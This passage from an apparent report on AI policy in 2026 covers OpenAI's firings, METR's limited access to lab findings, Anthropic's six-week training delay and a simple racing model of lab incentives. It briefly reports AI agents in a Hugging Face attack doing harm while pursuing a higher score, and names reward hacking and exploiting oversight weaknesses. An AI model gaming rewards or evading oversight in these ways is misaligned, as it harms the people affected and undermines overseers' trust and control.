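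ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed OpenAI's reply that the people it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot settle this without the evidence from the company's investigation. Korbak said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outside groups. If so, the firings somewhat weakened the norm, whatever the reason for them.

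The dispute also shows how much companies still control outside scrutiny. OpenAI had allowed METR only a limited inquiry into the July attack, and METR said the company had redacted some findings from a later review. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like an employee's. Hindustan Times noted one exception to what Anthropic's employees should share with them: the architecture of its models. A change of architecture could make a model's reasoning unreadable, so a safety assessor might especially want this information. Hibbard had asked for transparency about the means of advanced systems nine years earlier, but companies still treated some of those means as trade secrets.

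### Can a company slow down alone?

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest laboratories took only nine hours to endorse a slower pace of development. Anthropic acted on this more than two months later. On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of data.

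Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted they would make up for some of the lost time.

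Of all the decisions in 2026, Anthropic's decision to delay for six weeks looks most like a company making a sacrifice for safety before it had to. But Anthropic had raised about $81 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier, so it could easily afford the delay, though it now had public shareholders who might object. The delay also fell well short of what FLI had requested in 2023 and 2025. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he wanted laws that would make every company assess risks before training and submit to outside tests. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

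In the simple game above, no company would slow down alone. Some did, perhaps partly because an accident hurts the company that causes it. Suppose a laboratory that races has a 30% chance of an accident, which would lower its score by 5 points. Its expected loss is 1.5, so racing falls from 4 to 2.5 if its rival slows down and from 1 to −0.5 if its rival races. Slowing down is now better in both cases, even without a law or concern for other people. Hugging Face probably led every laboratory to raise its estimate of that risk.

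This also limits what we can infer about a norm from the pauses of 2026. A company has a self-interested reason to be cautious when it expects to bear the harm from its own accidents. That reason is much weaker when others would bear most of the harm, or when racing looks likely to bring a huge gain before anything goes wrong.

### What caused the shift?

The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the reformers persuaded their colleagues. Hinton, Bengio and Horvitz all signed the letter in January 2015, but their statements asking for limits on powerful AI date from 2023 or later, after language models had improved dramatically. By 2023, Russell's argument had been available for nine years, and Hinton says it was the machines that changed his mind about the timing of powerful AI.

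The early arguments and experiments contributed more to remedies for unwanted behaviour. In August 2026 OpenAI listed behaviours it wanted to prevent, including reward hacking and attempts to exploit weaknesses in oversight, in terms that Amodei and colleagues had helped to establish ten years before. OpenAI could start work on these behaviours at once because people had studied them when they were still harmless.

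The use of AI on real tasks explains the timing of changes in practice much better than statements do. After years of statements, OpenAI still had gaps in its monitoring, but it began rebuilding its defences within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Dietterich would have expected this, because he based his case on systems that were about to do dangerous work. The attack also supports Russell's argument, since the agents did harm while pursuing a higher score.

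Companies had financial reasons to favour both reliability and performance. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of influential papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Companies pay for reliability when customers notice its absence, but they also pay for performance, which may be why performance was valued almost without exception in the papers. In *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (September 2026), EconoTimes asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety pause or a strategic retreat. A coordinated slowdown could preserve the lead of the companies already in front, and large firms can afford audits that would ruin a small one. Over 1,200 employees supported the slowdown, but this is only limited evidence against a strategic motive, because many of them own shares in their employers.

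Public attention probably explains why the heads of companies spoke up when they did. Hindustan Times traced a national panic to METR's report on the Hugging Face attack and, days later, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace soon afterwards. The panic can't explain the employees' letter, which came out a month before METR's report.

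The field may also have changed because different people now lead it. Several researchers who worked on safety in 2016 went on to found or run large parts of the companies that build the leading systems, as the signatures on the 2026 letter show. Their rise would have changed what the field's leaders said even if no one had changed their mind. The surveys of AI researchers can't separate this effect from changes of mind, because Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published papers each time and did not follow the same people from 2016 to 2023.
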